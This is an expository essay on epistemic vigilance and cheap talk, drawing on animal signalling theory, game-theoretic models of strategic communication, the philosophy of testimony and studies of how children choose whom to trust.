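# Epistemic vigilance and why cheap human speech stays mostly reliable

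## Why is it puzzling that people can mostly believe what they are told?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms by which people guard against misinformation from others. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans need these mechanisms because they rely heavily on what others tell them, and others often have reasons to mislead. The subject draws on evolutionary biology, psychology and the philosophy of testimony, where testimony means any spoken or written statement that someone offers to another as true. The central problem is to explain why testimony is worth believing as often as it is.

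A man is selling a used car for cash to a stranger he will never meet again. The gearbox slips when the engine is cold, but the buyer comes on a warm afternoon. When she asks about the gearbox, he can describe the fault or say that he has never had any trouble. Either answer takes a few seconds, but the false one may be worth several hundred pounds to him. The buyer can't check it before she pays, and he will face no consequences afterwards. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them takes no money or effort, whether they are true or false, and they bind no one. The buyer can work all of this out, so it is puzzling that she asks at all.

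### Signals that mislead too often

Biologists ran into the same problem with animals, and their term "signal" is useful here. It means a behaviour or trait that evolved, or that someone produces, to affect a receiver, and that works because the receiver responds to it. Billings and Blumstein (2019), following John Maynard Smith and David Harper, require evolution on both sides. The signal evolved because of its effect, and it has that effect because the receiver's response evolved too. Chemicals in human sweat may guide mosquitoes to a meal, but they aren't signals under the definition Searcy and Nowicki (2005) use in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, because they don't benefit the person sweating. A male frog's croak does count as a signal. Larger males tend to croak deeper, so if females gain by mating with large males, the croak's pitch reliably signals a trait that is useful for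 them to know about.

Reliable communication is hard to explain when sender and receiver benefit from different responses. A small male frog, for example, would do better if females took him for a large one. Searcy and Nowicki apply this reasoning to threat displays. Suppose animals honestly signal how far they will go in a fight, and the less determined one gives way. An animal that always signals the highest level of aggression, whatever it intends to do, then wins contests without fighting, and bluffing spreads. Once bluffers are common, the display no longer predicts what an animal will do, so receivers should evolve to ignore it, and senders then have no reason to produce it.

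How often speakers can lie before believing them does more harm than good depends on what the listener stands to gain and lose. Suppose the car buyer gains £500 if she buys a sound car at the asking price and loses £1,500 if she buys a bad one. If she believes every seller who vouches for his gearbox, she comes out ahead only when more than three in four of them are telling the truth. More generally, if believing a true statement brings a gain *g*, believing a false one brings a loss *l*, and a share *p* of the statements are true, then belief beats ignoring the speaker when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, or *p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*). Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, describes birds among which about half of all alarm calls come when no predator is near. While the others take cover, the sentry that gave the call eats the food they have uncovered. The flock can still do well to heed the calls, since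 missing a hawk is far worse than losing a mouthful of food.

Many students of animal behaviour once assumed that communication was cooperative and that signals evolved to be clear and informative for the good of both parties. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked that assumption in 1978. They argued that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the animal performing it, so cooperation needs a special explanation. On their account, a signal is a means by which the sender manipulates the receiver. "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information", they wrote, in a passage that Searcy and Nowicki quote, and they thought it better still to drop the notion of information altogether. The ethologist Robert Hinde protested that they had attacked a straw man. Searcy and Nowicki accept that Hinde was partly right about the history, but they think the cooperative view did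 not survive the attack. They object to the manipulation view because it gives receivers no reason to respond.

In a second paper, in 1984, Krebs and Dawkins gave the receiver a larger role. As Noble summarises it in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, they expected conflicting interests to set off an arms race between manipulative senders and sceptical receivers, making signals ever more costly, while common interests would lead to cheap signals, or "conspiratorial whispers". Human speech fits this scheme badly because it is cheap, yet people use it even with those whose interests may conflict with their own, such as rivals, strangers and car salesmen.

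### Both sides have to gain

Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, applied the same reasoning to human testimony. For communication to last within a species, both senders and receivers must benefit in the long run. If only senders gained, selection would favour receivers who stopped attending, and senders would have nobody to influence. If only receivers gained, senders would stop communicating. The two parties' interests must therefore overlap, though they need not coincide. Sperber set out the possible results of a single exchange roughly as follows.

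| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is truthful | Speaker gains, listener gains | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |
| Speaker is untruthful | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |

The speaker's result is the same in both rows because it depends on whether the listener believes the message. She speaks to bring about some effect, and her effort is wasted if nobody believes her. She therefore picks the message that will have the effect she wants, and quite often that message is true. The listener's result depends on truth as well as trust. If he always trusts, he invites deception, and if he never does, he loses all the true testimony, so he does best by fitting his trust to the speaker, the topic and the occasion. Since human communication has lasted, Sperber infers that people can do this well enough to gain more from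 communication than they lose.

Sperber thinks that repeated dealings between the same people do not by themselves guarantee truthful speech, though he allows that the wish to stay credible often favours it. Repetition can make cooperation stable even among the selfish. In the standard model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating in any single round, although both do better if neither cheats, and players who retaliate against cheats can keep one another honest. Sperber thinks conversation differs from this game in two ways. First, cheating in the dilemma always benefits the cheat unless someone punishes it, whereas lying benefits the speaker only now and then, so one lie is poor evidence about the speaker's next statement on another subject. Second, people who refuse to listen to a speaker lose information, because every speaker knows things that no one else knows,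 if only about herself. The car buyer can go to another seller, but only this seller knows how this car's gearbox behaves in January. People do go on believing spouses, friends and politicians whom they have caught lying.

### Why the peacock's answer does not fit

A well-known biological explanation of honest signals does not plausibly extend to speech. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that some signals are reliable because they are wasteful. A peacock has to grow his train, carry it about and escape predators in spite of it, and a feeble bird cannot sustain a large one. Such a signal, called a handicap, stays honest because it is harder for a dishonest sender to produce than for an honest one. Theorists doubted the idea until Alan Grafen showed in 1990 that it could work, provided that display is a burden and, in the standard version, a heavier one for poor-quality males than for good ones.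 As Searcy and Nowicki explain the model, each male displays up to the point where his net benefit is greatest, and that point comes sooner for a weaker male, so the size of the display tracks the quality of the bird. In speech, however, saying "the gearbox is fine" takes the same effort whether or not it is true, so a seller with a bad car can say it as often and as warmly as a seller with a good one. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, concludes that handicaps cannot plausibly explain why human testimony is reliable, a point on which he and Sperber agree.

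### Vigilance, competence and benevolence

If the effort of speaking does not keep speakers honest, listeners might. Sperber and colleagues propose that they do so through vigilance, which they describe as the opposite of blind trust. This leaves plenty of room for trust. They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians pass within inches of one another without fear. The pedestrians monitor the paths of others, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention to anyone who is lurching or staring at the ground. A vigilant listener may likewise believe nearly everything she hears. Sperber and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that trust depends on vigilance, and that people "could not be mutually trustful" without it. Michaelian disputes this stronger claim.

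A listener can check who is speaking (source vigilance) or what the speaker says (content vigilance). Checking the source means judging the speaker's competence and benevolence. A competent speaker has true information on the topic, and a benevolent one is willing to share it truthfully with this audience. Benevolence here means only that willingness, so a seller who dislikes the buyer but still tells her the truth about the gearbox counts as benevolent. Both qualities vary with topic and circumstance. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

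The puzzle is mostly about speakers' goodwill. Sperber and colleagues point out that other people are on average wrong no more often than we are, because each of us is one of the "other people" to everyone else. They also know things we don't. Blindly trusting their competence might therefore be a decent policy, but it is riskier to trust their goodwill in the same way, because their interests seldom match ours exactly.

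### An older dispute

Philosophers argued about testimony long before anyone asked how it evolved. John Locke wrote in 1690 that other men's opinions floating in our brains make us "not one jot the more knowing", even if they happen to be true. On his view, each person has to work out knowledge for themselves. Thomas Reid took nearly the opposite position in 1764. He held that God had planted two matching principles in human beings, a propensity to speak the truth (the principle of veracity) and a disposition to believe what others say (the principle of credulity).

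If Reid is right there is not much of a puzzle left, because the seller's inclination to tell the truth meets the buyer's inclination to believe him. But an inclination to tell the truth when a lie would pay is just what Dawkins and Krebs said that natural selection would not be expected to produce. Someone who wants to keep Reid's picture without Reid's God has to say what maintains the veracity. (Reid himself, Sperber notes, went on to qualify the principle of credulity.)

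The modern descendants of the two positions are reductionism and anti-reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that perception, memory and ordinary inference can together justify reliance on testimony. On this view, a listener needs some reason to believe the speaker that does not itself rest on testimony. Elizabeth Fricker requires listeners to monitor speakers for dishonesty, a duty that Michaelian links to the psychological claims of Sperber and colleagues. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony is a source of justification in its own right. Tyler Burge's version entitles a listener to accept whatever a speaker presents as true and intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Both views face difficult cases. Reductionists have to account for the traveller who asks a passer-by the way to the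 station and seems to learn it with no evidence about the passer-by. A juror who believed each witness by default would seem negligent, which is a problem for anti-reductionism.

Both camps accept that people learn from testimony. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), they disagree about how and when. Much of their dispute is also about what a listener is entitled to believe, while the evolutionary puzzle is about what speakers and listeners do, and Sperber and colleagues keep the two questions separate. One anti-reductionist argument relevant to the evolutionary puzzle is that words could hardly have acquired stable shared meanings unless people used them truthfully most of the time. That may well be so, but it doesn't explain what keeps people truthful, and it is compatible with a good deal of lying. A used-car seller who falsely calls a car "fine", for example, relies on the buyer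 understanding the word in its usual sense.

### What "mostly reliable" means

The claim that human speech is mostly reliable is therefore modest. It means that listeners gain on balance from listening, given how much they discount what they hear. Biologists similarly call a signal honest on average if receivers do better by taking account of it than by ignoring it. Hurd gives the example of a city where 5 per cent of the $20 bills are counterfeit. People there still accept $20 bills, but every bill buys only $19 worth of goods.

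Human talk can be favourable on average even if sales patter, flattery and campaign promises are far from it. A favourable average therefore doesn't show that any particular kind of statement is usually true, that people are good at spotting lies, or that speakers are honest by nature. Sperber argues that a significant proportion of the beliefs people get from one another are probably false, and that one should expect this when communication is working properly, because part of its function is to serve speakers. The evidence that talk is favourable even on average is also rather indirect. It is mainly that communication is everywhere and has not collapsed, which is a reason to think that both sides gain but doesn't explain why.

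Several answers are on offer:

- Listeners check speakers and their claims well enough that lying often fails.
- Most speakers are honest anyway, and this honesty explains far more than any checking does, as Michaelian holds. (Sperber's reply has its thesis for a title: *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013).)
- Speakers have reputations to lose.
- A speaker who asserts something takes on responsibility for its truth, and others can hold that against her.
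- A signal that costs nothing to produce can stay honest if receivers' reactions make bluffing expensive, as in some of the game-theoretic models that Hurd surveys.

According to the last three, ordinary speech is not really cheap talk, though their reasons differ. The used-car sale looked hopeless because the example left out the seller's future dealings, his reputation and any recourse for the buyer. Most conversations have at least some of these.

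All of these explanations assume a human speaker who has her own interests and whom others can later blame. A large language model, a program that produces fluent text in reply to questions, gives answers that look like testimony, but it is not obvious which of these assumptions hold for it. It is unclear whether the model has anything resembling benevolence. The reputation at stake, and any responsibility for a false answer, may belong to the company that built it. People also judge its answers using habits of trust and suspicion they formed with other people.

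## How can speech that costs nothing stay honest when interests conflict?

Cheap talk can carry some information between people who want different things, provided the difference is small. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends her a message that costs him nothing. She then takes an action that affects them both. The paper works out the game's equilibria, which are pairs of rules, one for sending and one for responding, such that neither party would gain by changing only their own.

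### Vague messages survive where exact ones fail

Suppose a mechanic inspects a car and learns how much work it needs, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete overhaul), with every value equally likely. The owner can't judge this herself, and she wants to order exactly as much work as the car needs. The mechanic wants every car to get 0.1 more work than it needs, and this extra amount is his bias, *b*. Each of them loses the square of the gap between the work she orders and the work they wanted, so large gaps are much worse than small ones.

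Exact honesty can't last between these two. If the owner believed every number, the mechanic would report 0.6 for a car that needed 0.5. Once she learned to subtract 0.1, he would have to add 0.2 to get his way, and so on until she could learn very little from his numbers.

A vaguer way of talking can last. Suppose the mechanic says only that a car needs "a little" or "a lot", and the owner takes "a little" to mean below 0.3 and "a lot" to mean above it. Her best response is to order the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "a little" and 0.65 for "a lot". If a car needs 0.25, the mechanic would like 0.35. Saying "a little" gets him 0.20 less than he wants and saying "a lot" gets him 0.30 more, so he says "a little", which is true. If a car needs 0.35, he wants 0.45, and "a lot" comes closer. At exactly 0.3 he wants 0.4, halfway between the two responses, and doesn't mind which he says.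 He would still like to exaggerate slightly, but with only two messages to choose from, lying would get him an order further from what he wants than telling the truth.

Three messages would not work. For the mechanic to be indifferent at every boundary, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Two ranges, of 0.3 and 0.7, fill the scale. Three ranges would need lengths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. In general, *N* messages can work only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. With two messages, the split is at 1/2 − 2*b*, so it falls as the bias grows and reaches 0 when *b* is 0.25. At that bias or above, the owner learns nothing from the mechanic.

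Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect reports only the range that the truth lies in. The owner and the mechanic may not reach the most informative equilibrium. For example, if the owner ignores what the mechanic says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he doesn't choose them carefully, she is right to ignore him.

Even two crude messages cut the owner's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, and the mechanic's average loss falls by the same amount because her bad guesses hurt him too. Both would do better still if he always told her the exact figure, but he can't credibly promise that, since with each particular car he would be tempted to add a bit. A mechanic would therefore gain if he could arrange to be penalized for lying.

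The used-car seller is more biased than the mechanic. He wants the highest price whatever the state of the gearbox, so if his words are truly cheap talk, the buyer can learn nothing from them.

### People reveal more than the model allows

In laboratory experiments, Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders' messages revealed more about the true state than the theory predicts even in its most informative equilibrium, and that receivers relied on those messages more than predicted. Both still earned, on average, very nearly what they would have earned in that equilibrium.

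*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments and finds that people convey less as their interests diverge, as Sobel and Crawford predicted. It finds little or no support for their prediction that senders will report only a range containing the truth. Senders tend to exaggerate naively, by adding some amount to the true number. A receiver who works out the usual amount can subtract it and recover more of the truth than she could in equilibrium. The habit is unstable, though, because a sender facing such a receiver would do better to add more.

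People may reveal more than equilibrium predicts because they dislike lying or because they don't think the game through. If they don't think it through, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly cleverer sender exaggerates to exploit that receiver, a cleverer receiver allows for the exaggeration, and so on. People who stop after a step or two still reveal much of the truth. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had the same Taiwanese subjects play a game with five possible states and a simplified one with three. They again found overcommunication, and could sort subjects by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. Behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. That fits the idea that some overcommunication comes from confusion, since a dislike of lying shouldn't fade because there are fewer states to track, but it doesn't rule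 out such a dislike.

Economists can also build a dislike of lying into their models. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) modeled speakers who can lie but face a penalty for it. His model sits between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and models in which speakers can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. A penalty for lying can help speakers convey more information. It can be a bad conscience or a lawsuit, as long as truthful speakers avoid it.

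### Only the lie has to be expensive

Biologists reached the same conclusion from the opposite starting point. Zahavi had argued that honest signals must be wasteful, and the peacock's train seemed to support him. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed that honest signallers need not waste anything, even when their interests conflict with the receiver's, as long as signalling dishonestly would leave them worse off.

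Their simplest example works as follows. Each animal has some quality *q*, which it knows and others can't see, and it can display any level *s*. The cost of a display is

*D*(*q*, *s*) = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*, and infinite if *s* > *q*.

An animal can display any quality up to its own without harm, but a higher display would kill it. Receivers treat an animal better the higher it displays, so an animal of quality 6 displays 6 rather than 4 or 5. It would do better still if receivers took it for a 7, but it would not survive displaying 7. Every animal therefore displays its true quality, which is harmless to it, and receivers can rely on what they see.

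Real costs don't jump from nothing to death, and Lachmann and colleagues call this a toy example. The general requirement is milder: for every false level an animal might display, the benefit of seeming better must not exceed the extra cost of displaying that level instead of the true one. This restricts how fast the cost rises around the truth but leaves the cost of the honest display itself unrestricted.

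Lachmann and colleagues checked this on Charles Godfray's model of nestlings begging for food. A chick wants more food than its parent wants to give, because the parent is saving resources for later offspring. In their version, a chick already getting as much food as its parent wants to give would gain 0.04 in fitness for each further unit. To keep begging honest, its cost must rise at that rate at the honest level, but it can stay close to zero until just before. They constructed a smooth cost curve like this, and honest chicks lose less than 0.001 on it. Godfray had found that honest begging was costly because he assumed that a given amount of begging costs every chick the same, however hungry it is. This is reasonable if the main cost is attracting predators. Whether honesty can be free therefore depends on whether the cost can rise sharply at the honest level. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998),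 in *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, had already found cost-free honest signals in a simpler game between relatives, and everyone in that game did better with them than with costly ones.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) go further in *A general signalling theory*. They argue that the costs honest signallers bear are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, that Grafen misread his own model when he took it to vindicate Zahavi, and that biologists should drop the handicap principle. In their view, signals are honest when deception would lose the signaller more at the margin than it would gain. How much of Zahavi's idea survives is a question for biologists. For speech, the useful result is that explaining honesty requires looking at what happens to people who say something false, rather than at how much effort it takes to be honest.

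### What punishes a false sentence

Receivers can keep an easily produced signal honest by punishing exaggeration, as sparrows do. The size of the black bib on a male sparrow's throat indicates how well he fights, and a large bib takes hardly more effort to grow than a small one. But other sparrows attack birds whose bibs overstate their strength. Lachmann and colleagues argue that peacocks need a more demanding signal because peahens can't check it in time. A sparrow who doubts a rival's bib can come closer or start a fight. A peahen can't check a male's genes before she mates with him, and by the time her chicks reveal them it is too late to punish him. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict signals that are easy to produce where interests coincide or where receivers can check the claim, and more demanding ones elsewhere.

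Human speech looks more like the bib. In one of their examples, a dealer sells a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. If he claims 30, the buyer who finds out may sue him, hit him or damage his reputation. If he claims 10, which is equally false, she is unlikely to mind. The penalty rises steeply as he overstates the mileage but stays flat as he understates it, which is roughly the pattern needed to keep speech honest at no cost to honest speakers. Because people have little reason to punish falsehoods that don't harm the listener, many of these can persist, and this mechanism gives no reason to expect truthfulness in general.

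Lachmann and colleagues also argue that human language could hardly work if the effort of producing words had to keep speakers honest. They imagine a language of six words, in which a man asks a kinsman for food by naming a kind ("goat", "rabbit" or "apple") and a number from one to three. If effort had to keep him honest, "two" would have to be hard enough to say that a man who needs one goat wouldn't ask for two. But then nobody would bother to ask for two apples. The effort of saying single words can't keep all nine requests honest, and negation and longer sentences make the problem worse. Listeners respond to the whole sentence, so they can punish "goat, two" without making "two" harder to say. They can do this whatever the words sound like, so a language can use arbitrary sounds.

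Penalties imposed by listeners have two further effects. They are harder to reduce, because natural selection favours a peacock that can grow the same train with less energy, whereas a speaker has no control over how others treat liars. They also make misunderstanding dangerous. A sparrow whose rival misreads his honest bib still gets into a fight, and a speaker who is misheard may lose the listener's trust. Lachmann and colleagues think this would have favoured precise and rather redundant language.

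They describe all this as a sketch. Nobody had yet built a formal model in which social enforcement keeps arbitrary words both meaningful and honest. They also had not explained why anyone would take the trouble to punish liars when group members who don't punish them benefit too.

### Indices, handicaps and deterrents

Repeated interaction is one way around the problem of who punishes dishonesty. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, note that most earlier models allowed cheap signals only if both parties ranked the outcomes in the same order, though some allowed them if the parties ranked outcomes differently but badly wanted to coordinate. In their own model, cheap honest signals can evolve without either condition, as long as the same individuals keep meeting. An animal that recognises its companions can stop responding to one that has misled it, and it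 doesn't need to care about the good of the group to do so. Their example is female rhesus macaques, whose quiet calls seem to be cheap and honest, and to help them interact when their interests conflict.

Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of language, sorts what keeps signals honest into three kinds. The anthropologist Olivier Morin discusses this classification in ICCI's *No communication without reputation, no reputation without communication*, written for an online book club on Scott-Phillips's *Speaking Our Minds*.

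- An **index** has a physical tie to the thing it indicates. The pitch of a deer's call depends on the size of the animal, so a small deer can't sound like a big one.
- A **handicap**, such as the peacock's train, is costly even for honest signallers.
- A **deterrent** costs honest signallers nothing. It falls on dishonest ones when others find them out.

Morin isn't sure that indices are distinct from handicaps. A small deer might conceivably grow an enormous larynx and suffer terribly for it, so faking the call would be possible but very harmful to the deer. But he fully accepts the distinction between handicaps and deterrents, and illustrates it with diplomacy. A nuclear test is itself evidence of military capacity because it is costly to carry out. A declaration at the United Nations takes no effort and proves nothing on its own, but it may have unpleasant consequences if it is false.

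Of the three mechanisms, only deterrents could keep speech honest, because words have no physical tie to what they describe and a lie takes no more effort than the truth. In a 2008 paper that Morin quotes, Scott-Phillips gives two conditions under which deterrents are enough. Receivers must be able to check signals "with relative ease", and senders must suffer when receivers discover that a signal was unreliable. He thinks people meet both conditions. They remember who misled them and can refuse to deal with that person again, which hurts the person refused. Others then learn what happened through gossip.

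### When a lie doesn't pay

The two conditions combine into a single inequality. Let *G* be what a speaker gains from a lie, *x* the chance that the listener finds out, and *V* the value to him of everything he would then lose. If he tells the truth he keeps *V*. If he lies he gets *G* at once and keeps *V* only if nobody finds out, so he can expect *G* + (1 − *x*)*V*. Honesty pays when

*V* > *G* + (1 − *x*)*V*, or more simply *G* < *xV*.

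The gain from the lie must be smaller than the chance of exposure multiplied by the value lost.

To put numbers on it, suppose that a lie would gain the mechanic 10, and that each later visit from this customer is worth 2 to him. He values each visit at 0.9 of the one before it, perhaps because there is always a one-in-ten chance that she will move away before the next. This 0.9 is the discount factor. If exposure would end all their dealings, he stands to lose

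2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

The mechanic earns more by being honest if 10 < 18*x*, so the chance of exposure must exceed 10/18, or about 0.56. A mechanic who expects to be caught half the time therefore earns more by lying, even though the customer he risks losing is worth nearly twice what he gains from the lie. The table shows how much this threshold moves when one of the assumptions changes.

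| Situation | Value lost on exposure | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | more than 0.56 |
| The lie gains only 2 | 18 | more than 0.11 |
| The discount factor is 0.95 | 38 | more than 0.26 |
| The discount factor is 0.8 | 8 | no chance is high enough |
| Exposure loses him half of the later visits | 9 | no chance is high enough |
| Four equally good customers hear of it and leave too | 90 | more than 0.11 |
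| He will never see the customer again | 0 | no chance is high enough |

Sperber's point that people go on listening to known liars is relevant to the case in which the mechanic loses only half of the later visits. If customers forgive that readily, even certain exposure won't deter him, since he would give up 9 to gain 10. The case of the four other customers has the opposite effect, which is why accounts of honest speech rely so heavily on reputation.

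If customers sometimes mistake honesty for lying, the chance of catching a real lie must be higher still. Suppose the customer wrongly concludes one time in ten that an honest mechanic has lied to her, perhaps because a sound part fails by bad luck. Telling the truth no longer guarantees him the 18. The condition becomes *G* < (*x* − 0.1)*V*, and the chance of catching a real lie must now exceed about 0.66. Deterrence depends on how much more often liars get into trouble than honest people do.

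### One meeting, or no way to check

The condition fails completely in two situations. If the speaker and listener will never meet again and nobody else will hear about the lie, as with the used-car seller, then *V* is zero. If the listener can never check the claim, then *x* is zero, and it doesn't matter how much the speaker would lose if caught. A friend of thirty years who lies about loving the scarf is close to this second situation, because he would lose a great deal if he were caught but there is almost no chance that he will be.

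Lachmann and colleagues expect people to fall back on costly signals in these situations, and also when a lie would gain more than any likely punishment could take away. They mention conspicuous consumption, displaying wealth by spending it, as a human example. The parties can sometimes make cheap speech reliable by changing the situation. The seller can raise *x* by letting the buyer take the car to her own mechanic, and raise *V* by giving her a written guarantee that a court will enforce.

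Morin thinks that much ordinary talk is closer to the uncheckable case than Scott-Phillips allows. Useful testimony is mostly about things that are far away in space or time, so the listener can seldom check it on the spot. Suppose a man tells a companion that a distant tree is full of apples, and she finds that it bears manchineel, a poisonous fruit. Before she can call him a liar, she has to be sure that he wasn't mistaken and that she can tell the two trees apart herself. No one else saw the lie happen, so others learn of it only if she tells them, and they then have to decide whether to believe her. Morin considers this circular, because gossip is itself testimony and can be just as false as the talk it is supposed to keep honest.

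The psychologist Hugo Mercier answered part of this in the discussion below Morin's post. The listener can trust the man less without working out whether he was malicious, and that gives him a reason to take more care. Mercier suspects that many of the falsehoods people have to guard against come from negligent speakers, who pass on something they half heard because they don't care whether it is true. The prospect of losing trust should work well on them. Morin granted that telling liars from bunglers wasn't his most serious problem, but he thought Mercier's remedy crude. No incentive will make an ignorant man knowledgeable, and a listener who shuns him may miss the one thing he does know. Morin also stood by his point about checking. If the listener thinks the tree is a manchineel and the speaker insists that it is an apple tree, she can settle the matter only by eating the fruit.

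Mercier's reply seems right for the many everyday claims that listeners eventually test by acting on them, such as where a shop is or whether a bridge is open. It is less convincing for claims about motives, feelings or the distant past. It also assumes that people already had regular dealings they would not want to lose, and Morin asked how our ancestors came to have these before they could talk. In the same discussion, Scott-Phillips still held that reputation keeps nearly all human communication stable, but he conceded that he had no good answers yet to Morin's questions about how such a system began. He suggested that someone model the conditions under which it could begin.

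## How do listeners decide whom and what to believe?

Listeners can punish liars only if they notice some of the lies, and nobody has time to investigate everything they hear. Sperber and colleagues argue that much of the checking takes little extra effort, because listeners check a claim against the same beliefs they use to work out what the speaker means.

### Understanding takes a provisional kind of trust

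A car buyer who hears "the gearbox is fine" can understand what the seller wants her to believe without believing it. Sperber and colleagues therefore separate understanding a statement from accepting it. On their account, a remark triggers two processes in the listener at once, interpreting what the speaker means and assessing whether to believe it.

"Epistemic Vigilance" gives the example of a conversation about a dinner party. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne, and Andy objects that champagne is expensive. Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. He could understand Barbara to mean that Joan has some money, as most people do, which he already believes. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we should interpret others so as to agree with them as far as possible, which favours this reading. But this reading would make Barbara's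 reply pointless. Andy instead takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that would be worth telling him if it were true.

Sperber and colleagues say that Andy has adopted a "stance of trust". He is ready to change his mind about Joan to fit what Barbara said, rather than reinterpret her words to fit what he already thought. This trust is tentative. He relies on it to understand what she means, but he believes her only if he finds no reason to doubt her.

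To work out that meaning, Andy had to recall what he knew about Joan and about the price of champagne. He can then see that Barbara's claim conflicts with those beliefs. Sperber and colleagues call this coherence checking, and it is the main form of content vigilance in their account. It takes little effort because it uses only the few beliefs Andy needed to understand the remark, but it can leave out much that is relevant. If Joan once mentioned a rich aunt and Andy doesn't think of it now, he may wrongly reject what Barbara says.

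On this account, listeners assess an interpretation they have already reached. Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, argues that vigilance also helps them choose the interpretation. She borrows an example from Sperber (1994). Carol and John are at a party, and their babysitter usually leaves at midnight. Carol has arranged for her to stay until one, and doesn't know that John has found out. At half past eleven Carol is bored and says "It's late", hoping John will think of the babysitter. If John assumes Carol is being honest, he will misunderstand her. Because he knows she arranged for the babysitter to stay, he will suppose she means something else, such as the last train. He can understand what she means only if he suspects her of trying to deceive him. If Mazzarella is right, listeners sometimes need to judge a speaker's honesty before they can tell what she is claiming.

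### A contradiction forces a choice

When people see or hear for themselves that they were wrong, they usually just correct the belief. Someone who thought Joan was in the garden and then hears her voice in the living room changes his mind without reflection. Testimony is harder to judge because the speaker may be mistaken or lying.

Some conflicts between what listeners hear and what they already believe are easy to settle. If a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant round the corner, the listener dismisses the claim. If a man who looks about 22 says that he is 29, the listener believes him, since people know their own age and the listener was only guessing. Conflicts are difficult when a source the listener trusts contradicts a belief the listener is sure of.

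In an example from Sperber and colleagues, a listener believes that Gil is a doctor, and then Lucy, whom he trusts, tells him that Gil is only 22. The two claims conflict only because the listener also believes that medical training takes many years, and he is too sure of that to give it up. He must therefore either trust Lucy less or become less sure that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect him to make the smallest change that removes the conflict. Unless one option is clearly better, he will have to think about it consciously.

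They attach no numbers to the example, but a rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the listener was 90 per cent sure that Gil was a doctor and 95 per cent sure that Lucy would be right about his age, and that he treats these as independent. His belief about medical training rules out that both are true. Three possibilities remain:

- Gil is a doctor and Lucy is wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045.
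- Gil isn't a doctor and Lucy is right: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095.
- Gil isn't a doctor and Lucy is wrong anyway: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.

These add up to 0.145. The chance that Gil is a doctor is now 0.045/0.145, or 31 per cent, and the chance that Lucy is right is 66 per cent. The listener is less sure of both than he was, but he should believe Lucy. If he had been only 80 per cent sure of her, the same calculation would give a 64 per cent chance that Gil is a doctor and a 29 per cent chance that Lucy is right, so he should keep his old belief. His response to the claim depends heavily on how much he already trusted the speaker.

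### Children choose competent speakers before they suspect liars

Developmental psychologists study how people learn to judge speakers, usually by testing which of two informants young children believe. In *The ontogenesis of trust*, Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004) had children listen to accurate and inaccurate informants. Most four-year-olds trusted the accurate ones and expected them to stay accurate, but they ignored even a reliable informant who contradicted what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective.

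Many later experiments had similar results. Tong, Wang and Li (2019) compared them in *Children's Selective Trust* and found that the median preference for accepting the previously accurate informant's answer was 0.61 standard deviations at age three and 0.96 at age four. Accuracy can also outweigh a confident manner. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers accepted the confident informant's answer in 59 per cent of trials when they knew nothing else about the informants, and in about 40 per cent when they had heard that informant make mistakes.

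Children also prefer to believe likeable people. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020) pools 51 studies of children aged three to six, who preferred knowledgeable informants to ignorant ones and likeable informants to unpleasant ones. When the more knowledgeable informant was the unpleasant one, three-year-olds showed no consistent preference for knowledge, while four- to six-year-olds did. In the results that Tong and colleagues collected, however, the median preference for the accurate informant was around zero or slightly negative when the informants' social traits interfered.

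It is not clear how much reasoning goes into these choices. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice, which looks like a crude general impression. But from the age of three, children who have met one person good at naming toys and another good at mending them ask the first for names and the second for repairs. This looks more like a judgement of what each person is good at.

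Lies are much harder for young children. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies of children aged three to five. Three-year-olds already preferred what a kind informant told them to what a nasty one did, but children did not understand that what a liar had said was false until they were four. At about four, they also began to recognise a lie when they knew that the speaker meant to deceive them, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that preferring kind speakers, understanding that a lie is false and understanding that the liar intends to mislead are three separate abilities.

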